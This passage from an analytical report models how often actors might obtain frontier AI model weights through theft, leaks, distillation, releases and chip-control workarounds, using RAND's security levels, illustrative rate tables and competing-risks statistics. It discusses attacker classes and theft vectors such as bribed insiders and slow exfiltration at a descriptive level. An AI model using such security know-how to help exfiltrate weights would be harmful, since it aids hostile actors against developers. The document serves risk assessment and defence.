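If attackers make a attempts a year and each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

theft rate = a × p

Attackers differ enormously in skill and money, so it is better to do this separately for each class of attacker and add the results. The table does this for a single developer, using only illustrative numbers.

| Attackers | Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Thefts a year |
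|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001 |
| Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 50 | 0.01% | 0.005 |
| Criminal syndicates and insiders | 4 | 1% | 0.04 |
| State-backed groups, standard operations | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 |
| The most capable states, top-priority operations | 0.1 | 60% | 0.06 |
| All attackers | | | 0.206 |

States make fewer than one in a thousand of these attempts but account for more than three quarters of the rate. The number of attacks is therefore a poor measure of the danger, since nearly all of them come from people with almost no chance of succeeding.

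The sum must also include every developer that holds an equivalent model. If three developers each face the attackers in the table, the total is 0.62 a year, which gives a 46% chance that someone steals an equivalent model within a year. Perfect security at one developer would lower that total by a third, or by less if its attackers moved on to the other two.

This total is the rate at which anyone steals a model. An actor's combined rate should include only the thefts that would supply that actor. A spy agency will presumably keep what it steals, so its thefts wouldn't supply a hospital or a rival state. If four countries each made a quarter of the state attempts in the table, each country's rate against all three developers would be 3 × 0.16/4, or 0.12 a year.

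Defences can lower p by slowing theft as well as by keeping attackers out. The American research organisation RAND (2024) points out that frontier models take up terabytes of storage, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. To illustrate, suppose a developer has the same chance of noticing the copying each day and would take 30 days on average. A thief who needs ten days to copy the weights would then finish unnoticed 72% of the time, but one who needs 60 days would do so only 14% of the time. Limits on how fast data can leave a data centre lower p in this way.

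### RAND's framework

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about how someone might steal a model's weights. It listed 38 *attack vectors*, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories, including software flaws, compromised suppliers, physical break-ins and bribed staff. Attackers have used the vast majority of these vectors against real organisations.

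RAND also divided attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a matching security level for each. A developer at level 3, for example, should withstand the first three classes. The budgets and times below come from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, which is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop.

| Security level | Most capable attackers it should stop | Budget of one operation | Length |
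|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 | days |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | up to $10,000 | weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | up to $1 million | months |
| 4 | State-backed groups and intelligence agencies in standard operations | up to $10 million | a year |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | up to $1 billion | several years |

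For each vector and each class of attacker, RAND's experts scored the chance of success from 1 (low) to 5 (high). These scores can't replace p in the formula, because they describe single steps. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. An attacker who needs four steps, each with a 70% chance of success, gets the weights only 24% of the time. But an attacker can often try another vector when one fails, and RAND assumes that some vectors remain unknown to security experts. The scores also assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic security.

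The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states. This makes the rate harder to estimate, because states contribute most of it in the illustrative table. Eight of the vectors are probably feasible only for the two most capable classes of attacker.

RAND's list includes distillation among its AI-specific vectors, so distillation doesn't need to be added separately to a theft rate based on the full list.

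There is even less evidence about the number of attempts. Dean estimates that there are over 100 standard state-backed operations a year worldwide, against targets of every kind. If one in a hundred of them targeted frontier weights, there would be about one such attempt a year, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows the true share. The cost of an attack doesn't help much in estimating the number either. RAND notes that states reuse tools they have already built, so one more operation costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer.

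Automation may be raising the number. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes suspected Chinese break-ins at several American agencies, including break-ins to sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. The attackers used Artex, an AI tool that lets hackers attack multiple organisations. If the suspicion is correct, these break-ins also show that state hackers can get into networks whose owners have more experience with espionage than any AI company.

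### Where the leading developers stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic had found that neither company had enough protection against sophisticated state-backed hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Hindustan Times, 2026) repeats this finding. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at level 3.

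Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. The objection is a good reason to doubt the exact level, but a weaker reason to doubt that states could succeed, because Anthropic had said much the same in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The protections were not meant to cover sophisticated insiders or states with chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

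The treatment of insiders may explain the words "just below". RAND's third class includes people who already have access, but in May 2025 Anthropic changed its security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Security seems to have improved since Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 in December 2024, with Google perhaps at level 3. Dean expected the leading American companies to reach level 3 during 2026, which looks about right or slightly early.

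Better security may not lower the rate of theft, because attackers are improving too. Anthropic expects stronger models to help attackers faster than they help defenders, and expects attackers to have more targets as it adds data centres run by different providers. It also thinks theft will become more attractive as developers close the easier routes, a link between routes that the simple sum leaves out.

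### From a security level to a rate

A level becomes a rate once it has a probability and a period attached. Dean defines each level as a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt, by attackers of the matching class, to steal the weights in under two months. If such attackers make six two-month attempts in a row, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95 to the sixth power, or 74%. This leaves a 26% chance of a theft within the year. The corresponding rate is

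−6 × ln(0.95) = 0.31 a year

which means an average wait of a little over three years. A developer can therefore meet the standard exactly and still expect to lose its weights fairly soon if the attacks never stop. The table shows how the chance of a theft within a year depends on the number of attempts.

| Chance of withstanding one attempt | One attempt a year | Six attempts | Twelve attempts |
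|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 6% | 11% |
| 95% | 5% | 26% | 46% |
| 80% | 20% | 74% | 93% |

The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but they may not be. At one extreme, the 5% could be the chance that a developer has a weakness that every attacker of that class would find, with no chance of success otherwise. The yearly chance from six attempts would then be 5% instead of 26%. But attackers can learn from a failed attempt or keep part of the access they gained, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed.

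A level-3 rating includes no figure for attacks by states, the attackers that most worried the people who spoke to the Financial Times. If a level-3 developer had an 80% chance (again an illustrative number) of withstanding a two-month attempt by a state-backed group, continuous attempts would produce a theft rate of 1.3 a year.

The stronger attackers can also work for much longer than two months. Standard state operations can last a year, and top-priority ones can last several years. A developer that met Dean's standard for level 4 in every two-month stretch of a year-long operation would still have a 26% chance of losing its weights to that operation.

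### What forecasters expected

In Dean's April 2025 forecast, China steals the most advanced American model in early 2027, which has not yet arrived. The theft is one event in a scenario and has no probability attached, so it can't be used to estimate a rate. Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at AI security workshops and found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Most respondents also thought that AI companies would need government help to reach level 5.

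A forecast that comes with a number converts into a rate in the same way as the yearly probabilities earlier, except that the result is divided by the number of years. For a probability P of a theft within T years, the implied constant rate is

−ln(1 − P)/T

Suppose, for illustration, that in April 2025 the forecasters had put the chance of a theft before 2030 at 80%. The period is about 4.7 years, so the implied rate is 0.34 a year. A forecast of 60% would imply 0.19, and one of 90% would imply 0.49. These rates are for theft by any state from any American developer, so the rate for one state and one developer would be lower.

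The same formula works for the price in a forecasting market, where people bet on whether an event will happen. But a market can pay out only on a theft that becomes public before the deadline, so its price implies a rate for publicly known thefts, while a poll can cover secret ones too. Participants at a security workshop may also be unusually worried or well informed about theft.

### What a record without thefts can rule out

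Suppose that a search of the public record finds no confirmed theft of frontier weights. The length of that record then limits how high the rate could have been. A *developer-year* is one year during which one developer holds a model worth stealing. At a rate of λ per developer-year, the chance of seeing no theft in n developer-years is e^(−λn). Setting this equal to 5% and solving for λ gives

upper bound = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

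As an illustration, if five developers had no thefts over three years (15 developer-years), the 95% upper bound on the theft rate would be 0.2 a year for each developer. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no thefts would be less than 5%. The bound is the highest reasonably plausible rate given the record, so it should not be used as a best guess. A rate of 0.046 would give an even chance of seeing no thefts in the same period.

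The bound assumes that every theft becomes known. If only a fraction d does, known thefts occur at a rate of dλ and the bound rises to 3/(dn). With half of all thefts coming to light, it is 0.4 a year. The count of confirmed cases matters as well, because even one theft raises the bound considerably:

| Confirmed thefts in 15 developer-years | Bound if all thefts become known | If half do | If one in ten does |
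|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| One | 0.32 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| Two | 0.42 | 0.84 | 4.2 |

The last column rules out almost nothing, and it may be the most realistic for states. Many national security experts told RAND that, of the attacks by well-resourced states they knew about, the vast majority never became public. Dean is more optimistic about detection by governments and has the United States discover the Chinese theft within a month. Both could be right, since a government that discovers a theft doesn't have to announce it.

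Thefts may also take years to come to light. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. If every theft eventually became public but took two years to do so, only the first of the three years would count for each of the five developers. That would leave five developer-years and raise the bound from 0.2 to 0.6.

A search for past thefts has to separate stolen weights from unauthorised use. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at companies that label its data had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights, so the incident belongs with the routes to temporary use. It is still useful evidence about detection, because Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it but,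 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, learned of it from an outside tip after the path had been open for several weeks.

The two methods are most useful as a check on each other. If developers exactly met Dean's standard and were attacked continuously, each would suffer 0.31 thefts a year. Over 15 developer-years, the expected total would be between four and five thefts, with about a 1% chance of none. If no thefts are known from that period, attackers try less often, developers resist them better, or most thefts stay secret. At the earlier illustrative table's rate of 0.206 a year, having no known thefts would be surprising if every theft became known (a 5% chance) but not if half did (21%).

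Even a long, clean record applies mainly to the past. In 2023, a developer's model was less valuable and probably drew fewer serious theft attempts than in 2026, but security was worse. Pooling developer-years from both periods gives an average over conditions that have changed.

### Leaks

Once weights leak publicly, anyone who finds them can download a copy without effort. The rate of public leaks is therefore the same for a spy agency and a hobbyist, even though their rates of theft differ greatly. A public leak is also a common shock, because it supplies every actor at once.

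In 2024 RAND counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's LLaMA, whose weights became public within a week of its release in 2023. The other was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024 and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders. LLaMA leaked within a week, which would imply a rate of about 52 leaks a year. That is reasonable for weights sent to many researchers but far too high for a model that stays on its developer's own servers. Customers of a gated preview such as Mythos Preview get only hosted access, so they have no weights to leak. A leak of such a model would have to come from the developer's staff or from a company that hosts the model for the developer.

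A simple estimate multiplies the number of people who can copy the weights by the rate at which each of them leaks:

leak rate = number of people with access × leaks per person per year

Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees of the leading companies could interact with model weights in their daily work in late 2024. If each had an illustrative 1 in 50,000 chance of publishing them in a given year, the leak rate would be 0.02 a year, the figure used for leakage in earlier tables. Limiting access to 100 people would lower it to 0.002. This calculation treats everyone as equally likely to leak, so it would overstate the benefit of limiting access if the people who lost it were the most trustworthy.

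Insiders who secretly pass weights to a foreign government are better counted under theft than under leaks, because only that government benefits. Including them in both the leak rate and the attempts by states would count them twice. Dean assumed that about 0.5% of the employees with access to a leading American company's research secrets were leaking them to China, a share based roughly on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project.

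Anyone who steals weights or receives leaked ones needs enough chips to run them, just like someone who downloads an open-weight model. The only other requirement RAND lists is knowledge of the model's design, which an attacker might be able to work out from the weights.

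## When routes or actors depend on each other

Nearly every route to a frontier model needs chips to train or run the model, so one export rule can slow several routes at once. Adding the separate rates assumes the routes have no such links, so the total can be badly wrong even if each rate is right.

### How wrong the sum can be

The illustrative actor with six routes has a 61% chance of getting a substitute within a year if the routes are independent. In 100 equally likely versions of the coming year, a foreign or competing release would supply the actor in about 30, independent development in 26, distillation in 14, and theft, intermediaries and leakage in another 15 between them. The number of versions with at least one success depends on how much these overlap. It would be 30 if the other routes succeeded only in versions that also had a release, and 84 if no version had more than one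 success (the figures above add to 85 because of rounding).

The same limits apply to any set of routes:

largest single probability ≤ chance of acquisition ≤ sum of the probabilities (or 100%, if the sum is higher)

Statisticians call these the *Fréchet bounds*. They depend on the period, as the table shows for the illustrative actor.

| Chance of acquisition within | Lowest possible | If routes are independent | Highest possible |
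|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.9% | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| 1 year | 30% | 61% | 84% |
| 2 years | 50% | 85% | 100% |

Over a single month, assuming that routes are independent gives almost the highest possible probability that at least one succeeds, because two routes would rarely both succeed in the same month. Dependence could cut that probability by more than half but could hardly raise it. Over a year, assuming independence could make the estimate much too high or much too low.

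An analyst can usually tell whether dependence is more likely to raise or lower the chance that at least one route succeeds, relative to independence. Routes that need the same chips or engineers tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers that chance. When an actor takes up one route because another has failed, its successes overlap less, which raises the chance.

The American chip rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is an example of a shared cause. It requires licences before data centres outside China can give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. According to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective.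 The new rule could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power.

That would also delay actors who have never trained a model. The average wait is the lag plus half the interval between releases, by the formula given earlier for open-weight releases. An actor that relied only on Moonshot would wait three months longer on average if the interval doubled, even if each new model were no further behind the frontier than before.

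Shared causes don't always change the result much. The five developers in the earlier example each had a release rate of 0.07, for a total of 0.35. Suppose that enforcement of a chip rule is equally likely to be strict or lax, and that each developer's rate would be 0.035 under strict enforcement and 0.105 under lax enforcement (illustrative figures). The chance of at least one release within a year is then 28%, compared with 30% if the developers were independent. The error from assuming independence grows when rates are higher and the gap between good and bad conditions is wider, as it is between a state and a small company.

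### Actors that are good at several routes

Commey observes that a state agency, a criminal organisation or a well-funded competitor may be able to steal weights, distil a model, buy access or use a foreign release, while defenders with few resources often have none of these routes. Commey therefore assigns different rates to sophisticated adversaries and defenders, but gives every actor within a group the same rate, even though the adversary group could include both a major intelligence service and a criminal gang.

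Suppose that half the actors in a group have a combined rate of 1.8 a year and the other half have a rate of 0.1. The average is still 0.95, but the results are very different from those for a uniform group (all illustrative):

| Time | Have a model, if every actor's rate is 0.95 | Have a model, in the mixed group | Average rate of mixed-group actors still without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
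| 6 months | 38% | 32% | 0.61 |
| 1 year | 61% | 46% | 0.36 |
| 2 years | 85% | 58% | 0.15 |
| 3 years | 94% | 63% | 0.11 |

The yearly chance falls to 46% because the capable actors gain less from a higher rate than the others lose from a lower one. Raising an actor's rate from 0.95 to 1.8 increases its yearly chance from 61% to 83%, while lowering the rate to 0.1 cuts the chance to 10%. The average wait rises even more, from 1.05 years to 5.3, almost entirely because of the less capable half.

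The last column falls even though no actor's own rate changes, because capable actors get a model early and leave the group still waiting. They make up half of that group at the start, 15% after a year and 3% after two. Statisticians call such hidden differences *frailty*, a term from the study of mortality, where the frailest people tend to die first.

A developer that tightened its security at the start of this period might see the rate fall by more than 60% in a year and credit the new measures, when the rate fell because the actors most able to get a model already had one. One way to check for this is to follow the same actors through several generations of models. If the same few are first each time, they probably differ in ability, because luck alone would change the order a good deal.

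Shared ability also makes the routes dependent across the group as a whole. Suppose the capable actors are better at all six routes in the same proportion. An analyst who correctly measured each route's success rate across the group, then combined the six rates as if the routes were independent, would calculate a yearly chance of 57%. The true figure is 46%, because the same capable actors account for most of the successes on every route.

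This example exaggerates the effect for public releases and leaks, which make a model available to anyone who has enough chips. Ability matters more for theft, distillation and independent development, so it would be better to let those three rates vary together from actor to actor and to treat releases separately.

### Actors that change routes

An actor that can't get a model by one route may work harder on the others. In the effort model mentioned earlier, Commey writes the actor's rate as

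λ(e) = λ̄ + ke

where e is the actor's effort, λ̄ is the rate it would have without any effort, and k is how much each unit of effort adds. Effort costs the actor ce²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. Its best choice satisfies

ce = vk/(λ̄ + ke + ρ)²

The left side is the cost of slightly more effort, and the right side is the value of the time it saves. v is the value of having access, and ρ (rho) is the discount rate, which measures how much the actor prefers access now to access later. Lowering λ̄ makes the right side larger, so the actor tries harder. The extra effort never fully restores the rate, though. If the rate returned to its old level, so would the value of more effort, and the actor would have no reason to keep up the extra effort.

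Suppose the discount rate is Commey's 0.35, k is 1, and effort provides 0.40 of the earlier total rate of 0.95 a year. If foreign and competing releases then stop, the part of the rate that doesn't depend on effort falls from 0.55 to 0.20. With v and c unchanged, the actor raises effort's contribution from 0.40 to 0.55, so its total rate falls to 0.75 instead of 0.60. Its average wait grows by 3.3 months, less than half the 7.4 months calculated earlier for an actor that doesn't respond.

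Commey's equation covers one combined rate, so it can show that an actor tries harder but not which route the extra effort goes into. That requires a separate rate for each route. Suppose an actor has one unit of effort to divide between two routes (again illustrative):

rate of the first route = 0.8√e₁

rate of the second route = 0.6√e₂

e₁ + e₂ = 1

The square roots give diminishing returns, so doubling a route's rate takes four times the effort. The actor gets the highest combined rate by putting 0.64 into the first route and 0.36 into the second, because at that split a little more effort would add the same amount to either rate. The two rates are then also 0.64 and 0.36, and the combined rate is 1.0, for an average wait of one year.

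If a developer closes the first route, the actor can put all its effort into the second, which raises that route's rate to 0.6. The average wait is then 1.7 years, 8 months longer than before. Simply subtracting the first route's rate from the total would leave a rate of 0.36 and an average wait of 2.8 years, which overestimates the added delay at 21 months.

Closing only the second route would lower the combined rate from 1.0 to 0.8. The two closures reduce the rate by 0.4 and 0.2 separately, but by 1.0 together, because the actor has no other route to shift its effort to. Whichever route is closed second therefore removes more than it would alone, whereas in the earlier tables closing a route always lowered the rate by the same amount.

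The calculation also assumes that effort moves easily between routes. An intelligence service's hackers can't readily become model trainers, although the service can spend its money on either. If the actor had been putting no effort into a route, closing that route would free none for the others.

### Evidence from terrorism and smuggling

The best measurements of this kind of shifting come from airport security. Airports around the world installed metal detectors in early 1973. The economist William Landes estimated that, without them, the United States would have had at least 2.7 more hijackings per quarter. Because he counted only hijackings, his early study could not show whether terrorists had turned to other kinds of attack.

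Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to study several types of attack together. They used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of every type, and tested whether policies changed the pattern. Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages. Stronger defences at embassies reduced sieges but increased assassinations in the long run.

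*What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, a later review by Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), reports that hijackings fell worldwide by just over 12 per quarter. Other hostage-takings rose by about four per quarter at first and by just over five in the longer run, offsetting about a third and then slightly over 40% of the reduction. In the example with two routes, shifted effort recovers 0.24 of the 0.64 that the actor lost, or 38%, which is close to the hijacking figures only by coincidence.

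Counting incidents understates the harm from this shift. Attacks that killed or injured people rose by about nine per quarter in the short run and twelve in the long run, because few hijackings before 2001 had caused casualties. Closing one route to a frontier model could likewise push an actor towards a more harmful route. An agency that loses its reseller account might try to steal the weights, which the developer could not take back.

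Smugglers also change routes. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, studied close mayoral elections in Mexico between 2007 and 2010. Mayors from the National Action Party tended to support crackdowns on drug trafficking, and chance largely determines who wins a close election. Dell built a model of the road network in which traffickers took the cheapest route to the American border and avoided towns where the party had narrowly won. When the model predicted a new route through a municipality, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18%. This is strong evidence that some traffic moved, but Dell did not estimate what share, because that would require implausible assumptions about drug cultivation and seizure rates.

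Research on other crimes gives less reason to expect shifting. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of the 574 observations. In 27%, crime fell outside the targeted area as well. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the original reduction.

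Even the metal detectors did more than shift attacks elsewhere. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, followed terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived, and found a mixture of shifts and unexpected reductions across types of attack, targets and weapons. Enders and Sandler had also found that some types of attack rose and fell together. Routes to a model can do the same. For example, a developer that stops resellers also makes its model harder to distil.

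When a route closes, states and AI companies are probably more likely to switch to another than the average offender in the crime studies. A thief who finds one car locked can do without it, but a government that wants a frontier model will probably still want it next year and can pay for another way to get it. Amateurs who try a stolen password out of curiosity are more like the car thief, so closing a route to them might reduce the overall rate by nearly the full amount they contributed through it.

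### How Chinese developers responded to chip controls

Chinese AI companies have changed their methods several times as American controls tightened. *中国AI大迁徙* ("China's great AI migration", 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes engineers who flew to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of data in March 2025 to use a data centre there. Developers later rented chips abroad remotely. By one estimate in the article, Chinese companies could use the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips this way, three quarters of them in Southeast Asia. Reuters' *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report, says that training abroad increased steadily after the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip.

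The November 2026 rule also restricts this option. Huxiu reports that the rule applies above the equivalent of about 750 H100s, with a 90-day grace period, and that Moonshot has given up a $150 million lease in Indonesia. Work is moving to Chinese chips, which DeepSeek had already used for part of V4-Pro's training. Other developers have turned to distillation. AsiaOne describes its growing use in China as partly an attempt to offset the chip shortage.

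Earlier work on controlling computing power predicted this pattern. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes a warning that "squeezing one part of the supply chain puts pressure on other parts", along with the expectation that actors without the best chips will look for ways to use more of the weaker ones.

This evidence doesn't measure how much of the lost rate the companies recovered. Training abroad might have grown even without the H20 restrictions, because AI companies were training larger models. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot's expected slower schedule suggest that shifting makes up for only part of the loss, particularly when distilling models and renting chips become harder at the same time. Z.ai has found another partial substitute in a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it released on November 23. The model has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as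 models with two to three trillion.

### One event that supplies many actors

Commey treats the acquisition times of different actors as independent, which rules out common shocks such as a public leak. But the paper's own examples include such shocks, such as DeepSeek's publication of R1 in January 2025, which made a capable reasoning model available to several classes of actor on the same day.

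A model by the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin allows for dependence between actors. Each actor has its own rate for routes that supply only that actor, and all the actors share one rate for an event that would supply everyone. An actor acquires a frontier AI model through one of its own routes or through the shared event, whichever comes first.

Suppose that ten actors each have a private rate of 0.6 a year and share a release rate of 0.35. Each actor's combined rate is 0.95, so its own chance of acquiring a model is the same as before. The table compares these actors with ten independent actors that have the same combined rate. All the numbers are illustrative.

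| | Ten independent actors | Ten actors with a shared release |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number with a model after a year | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Average time until the first acquisition | 38 days | 57 days |
| Chance that all ten have a model within a year | 0.8% | 30% |

The expected number is the same, 6.1, because it depends only on each actor's own 61% chance. But this is an average across years with and without a release. All ten actors have a model in the 30% of years with a release, and an average of 4.5 have one in the other 70%.

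The first acquisition comes later with a shared release because ten independent actors have ten separate chances of an early release, at 0.35 each, while the others have only one between them. The total rate for the first acquisition is

10 × 0.6 + 0.35 = 6.35 a year

instead of 10 × 0.95, or 9.5. A release is the first event in only 5.5% of cases, although it would come first for any particular actor 37% of the time.

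The relevant row of the table depends on the danger. If one group with a model could cause a catastrophe, the first acquisition matters most. If each criminal gang with a model adds roughly the same amount of harm, the expected number of gangs with a model is the better measure. Preventing the shared release would delay the first acquisition by only three or four days but would reduce the chance that all ten have a model within a year from 30% to about 0.03%.

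The average wait for the first acquisition is also very sensitive to the assumption that rates are constant. Under that assumption, with a hundred actors instead of ten, someone would get a model after six days on average, which is too soon for anyone to have trained one. If the ten independent actors had rates that started at zero and rose in proportion to time, with the same average wait of 1.05 years each, the first would succeed after about four months instead of 38 days. How the rates change over time affects the wait for the first acquisition more than the shared release does.

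The full Marshall–Olkin model has a separate event for every group of actors. With three actors there are seven events: one for each actor alone, one for each pair, and one for all three. With ten actors there are 1,023, far too many to estimate, but most would have a rate of zero. A useful version might have one event for a public release or leak and another for a government sharing a model with its allies. A release or leak would supply only actors that could run the model, so actors that couldn't would need a separate estimate.

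### Actors that supply or compete with each other

An actor that has a model can also pass it on, so each acquisition may make the next one more likely. Commey leaves this out, along with coalitions and actors that learn from each other. A simple way to include it is

rate of an actor without a model = its own rate + β × number of actors that have one

where β (beta) is the rate at which any one holder passes the model to any one other actor. Suppose that ten actors each have a rate of 0.95 of their own and that β is 0.2, so that a given holder would take five years on average to supply a given actor (illustrative). The first acquisition still takes 38 days, because until then nobody has anything to pass on. But the average time until all ten have a model falls from 3.1 years to 1.4. When only one actor is left without a model, its rate has risen to 2.75.

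A theft that supplies one actor therefore shortens the wait for all the others, so counting only the thief's delay understates the value of preventing it. The size of β depends on who holds the model. It would be close to zero for an intelligence service, but a company that distils a model and publishes the student's weights supplies everyone who can run them, which creates a common shock. Capabilities can also be passed on more than once. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Western laboratories use Chinese open models as teachers. If American agencies are right about how some of those models were trained, capabilities that began in American models are reaching other American companies through China.

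Actors can also slow each other down by competing for chips, engineers and data, so when one loses access, the rest may find these easier to get. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and November 24, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. The new rule may not explain the whole fall. If costs were already falling threefold a year, a developer whose total costs fell by a further 7% and stayed lower could afford a given model about 24 days sooner.

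## Working out which route an acquisition came from

Most of the rates used so far are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. In principle, researchers could estimate them from a record of which actors acquired a model, when, and by which route.

### Counting acquisitions and waiting time

The formula given earlier for distillation records also works for several routes at once, if the record gives the route of every acquisition:

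rate of route j = number of acquisitions by route j / total time that all the actors spent without a model

Suppose researchers follow eight actors for two years. Four get a model from a release and two build their own, and these six take an average of one year. The other two still have no model after two years. The six successful actors waited a total of six years and the other two waited a total of four, which makes ten actor-years. The rates are therefore 4/10, or 0.4 per actor-year, for releases and 2/10, or 0.2 per actor-year, for development. The combined rate is 0.6 per actor-year.

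As before, the total includes the time that actors still waiting have spent so far. Statisticians call these waits *censored* because we know only their minimum length. Leaving them out would raise the combined rate to 6/6, or 1.0 a year, and shorten the estimated average wait from 20 months to 12.

Every route has the same denominator because an actor without a model could acquire one by any route. An actor that downloads a release after a year adds one year without successful development to the denominator and is then no longer counted. The method again assumes independence, meaning that this actor would otherwise have gone on to build a model at the same rate as the actors still waiting.

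Six acquisitions are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.0 a year for releases and from about 0.02 to 0.7 a year for development. If all four downloads were of the same open-weight model, the record contains only one release, and the evidence is even weaker.

Assigning an acquisition to the wrong route distorts the combined rate less than missing the acquisition altogether. If one of the two developers had secretly distilled its model, development and distillation would each have a rate of 0.1, but the combined rate would still be 0.6. If one of the two waiting actors had secretly stolen a model after six months, there would really have been seven acquisitions in 8.5 actor-years, a combined rate of 0.82.

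No such record exists for frontier models. Commey compares the release dates of five models but considers five cases too few to estimate acquisition rates. The paper lists six quantities as unmeasured, including the time sophisticated actors need to get a substitute by any route.

### What first arrivals can't reveal

Even a complete and accurate record would show only the first route to succeed for each actor, not when the other routes would have succeeded. As a result, however the routes are actually linked, some model with independent routes reproduces the record exactly. David Cox published this limit in 1959, and Tsiatis (1975) proved it for any number of causes (here, routes) in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*.

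The proof constructs that model. For each route and each moment, calculate

independent rate of route j = first arrivals by route j per unit of time / share of actors still waiting

and treat the result as the route's own rate. These rates add up to the observed combined rate at every moment and give each route its observed share of the arrivals. The calculation works for any record, so an independent model always fits. Tsiatis complained that researchers often welcomed a good fit as if it supported their assumption of independence.

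In Tsiatis's example, an animal can die of two causes. The chance that the first cause would strike after age t₁ and the second after age t₂ is

e^(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂)

where the last term links the causes. If only the first cause existed, 37% of the animals would live to age 10. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 14% from a perfect record of the deaths.

The same problem arises when predicting the effect of closing a route. Suppose the rates are 0.4 for releases and 0.2 for development, and the record is large enough to leave no sampling error. With both routes open, the average wait is 1.7 years and 70% of actors have a model within two years. The table uses illustrative figures to compare three assumptions about the actors that used a release, all of which would produce exactly the same record.

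| When these actors would otherwise have built their own model | Average wait without releases | Chance within two years without releases |
|---|---|---|
| Three months later | 1.8 years | 67% |
| Five years later on average (independent routes) | 5 years | 33% |
| Never | undefined | 23% |

Stopping releases would hardly lower the combined rate in the top row but would lower it a lot in the bottom row. The effect could be even larger if the actors that built their own models had learned from released ones. My earlier calculations of the effect of closing a route mostly assumed independence, as in the middle row. The combined rate of 0.6 is safe to use for forecasts that assume conditions stay the same.

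Reliability engineers have the same difficulty with machines that have several parts. Bedford and Lindqvist (2004) note in *The Identifiability Problem for Repairable Systems Subject to Competing Risks* that engineers who know only when each failure happened and which part failed can't work out how long each part would last alone unless they make assumptions they can't test from those data.

Information about the actors can help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which such information overcomes the Cox–Tsiatis limit. A characteristic would be useful if it strongly affected one route and barely affected the others.

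Chinese developers may differ in how much they rely on distillation. The blog Interconnected argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from other parts of the business. If so, blocking distillation should delay the independent laboratories more, and comparing the two groups would give some idea of how much distillation matters. But the blog made this argument before Anthropic attributed the largest distillation campaign against its models to Alibaba, a large technology company, which weakens the contrast. Each group also contains only a few laboratories.

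### The dispute over Kimi K3

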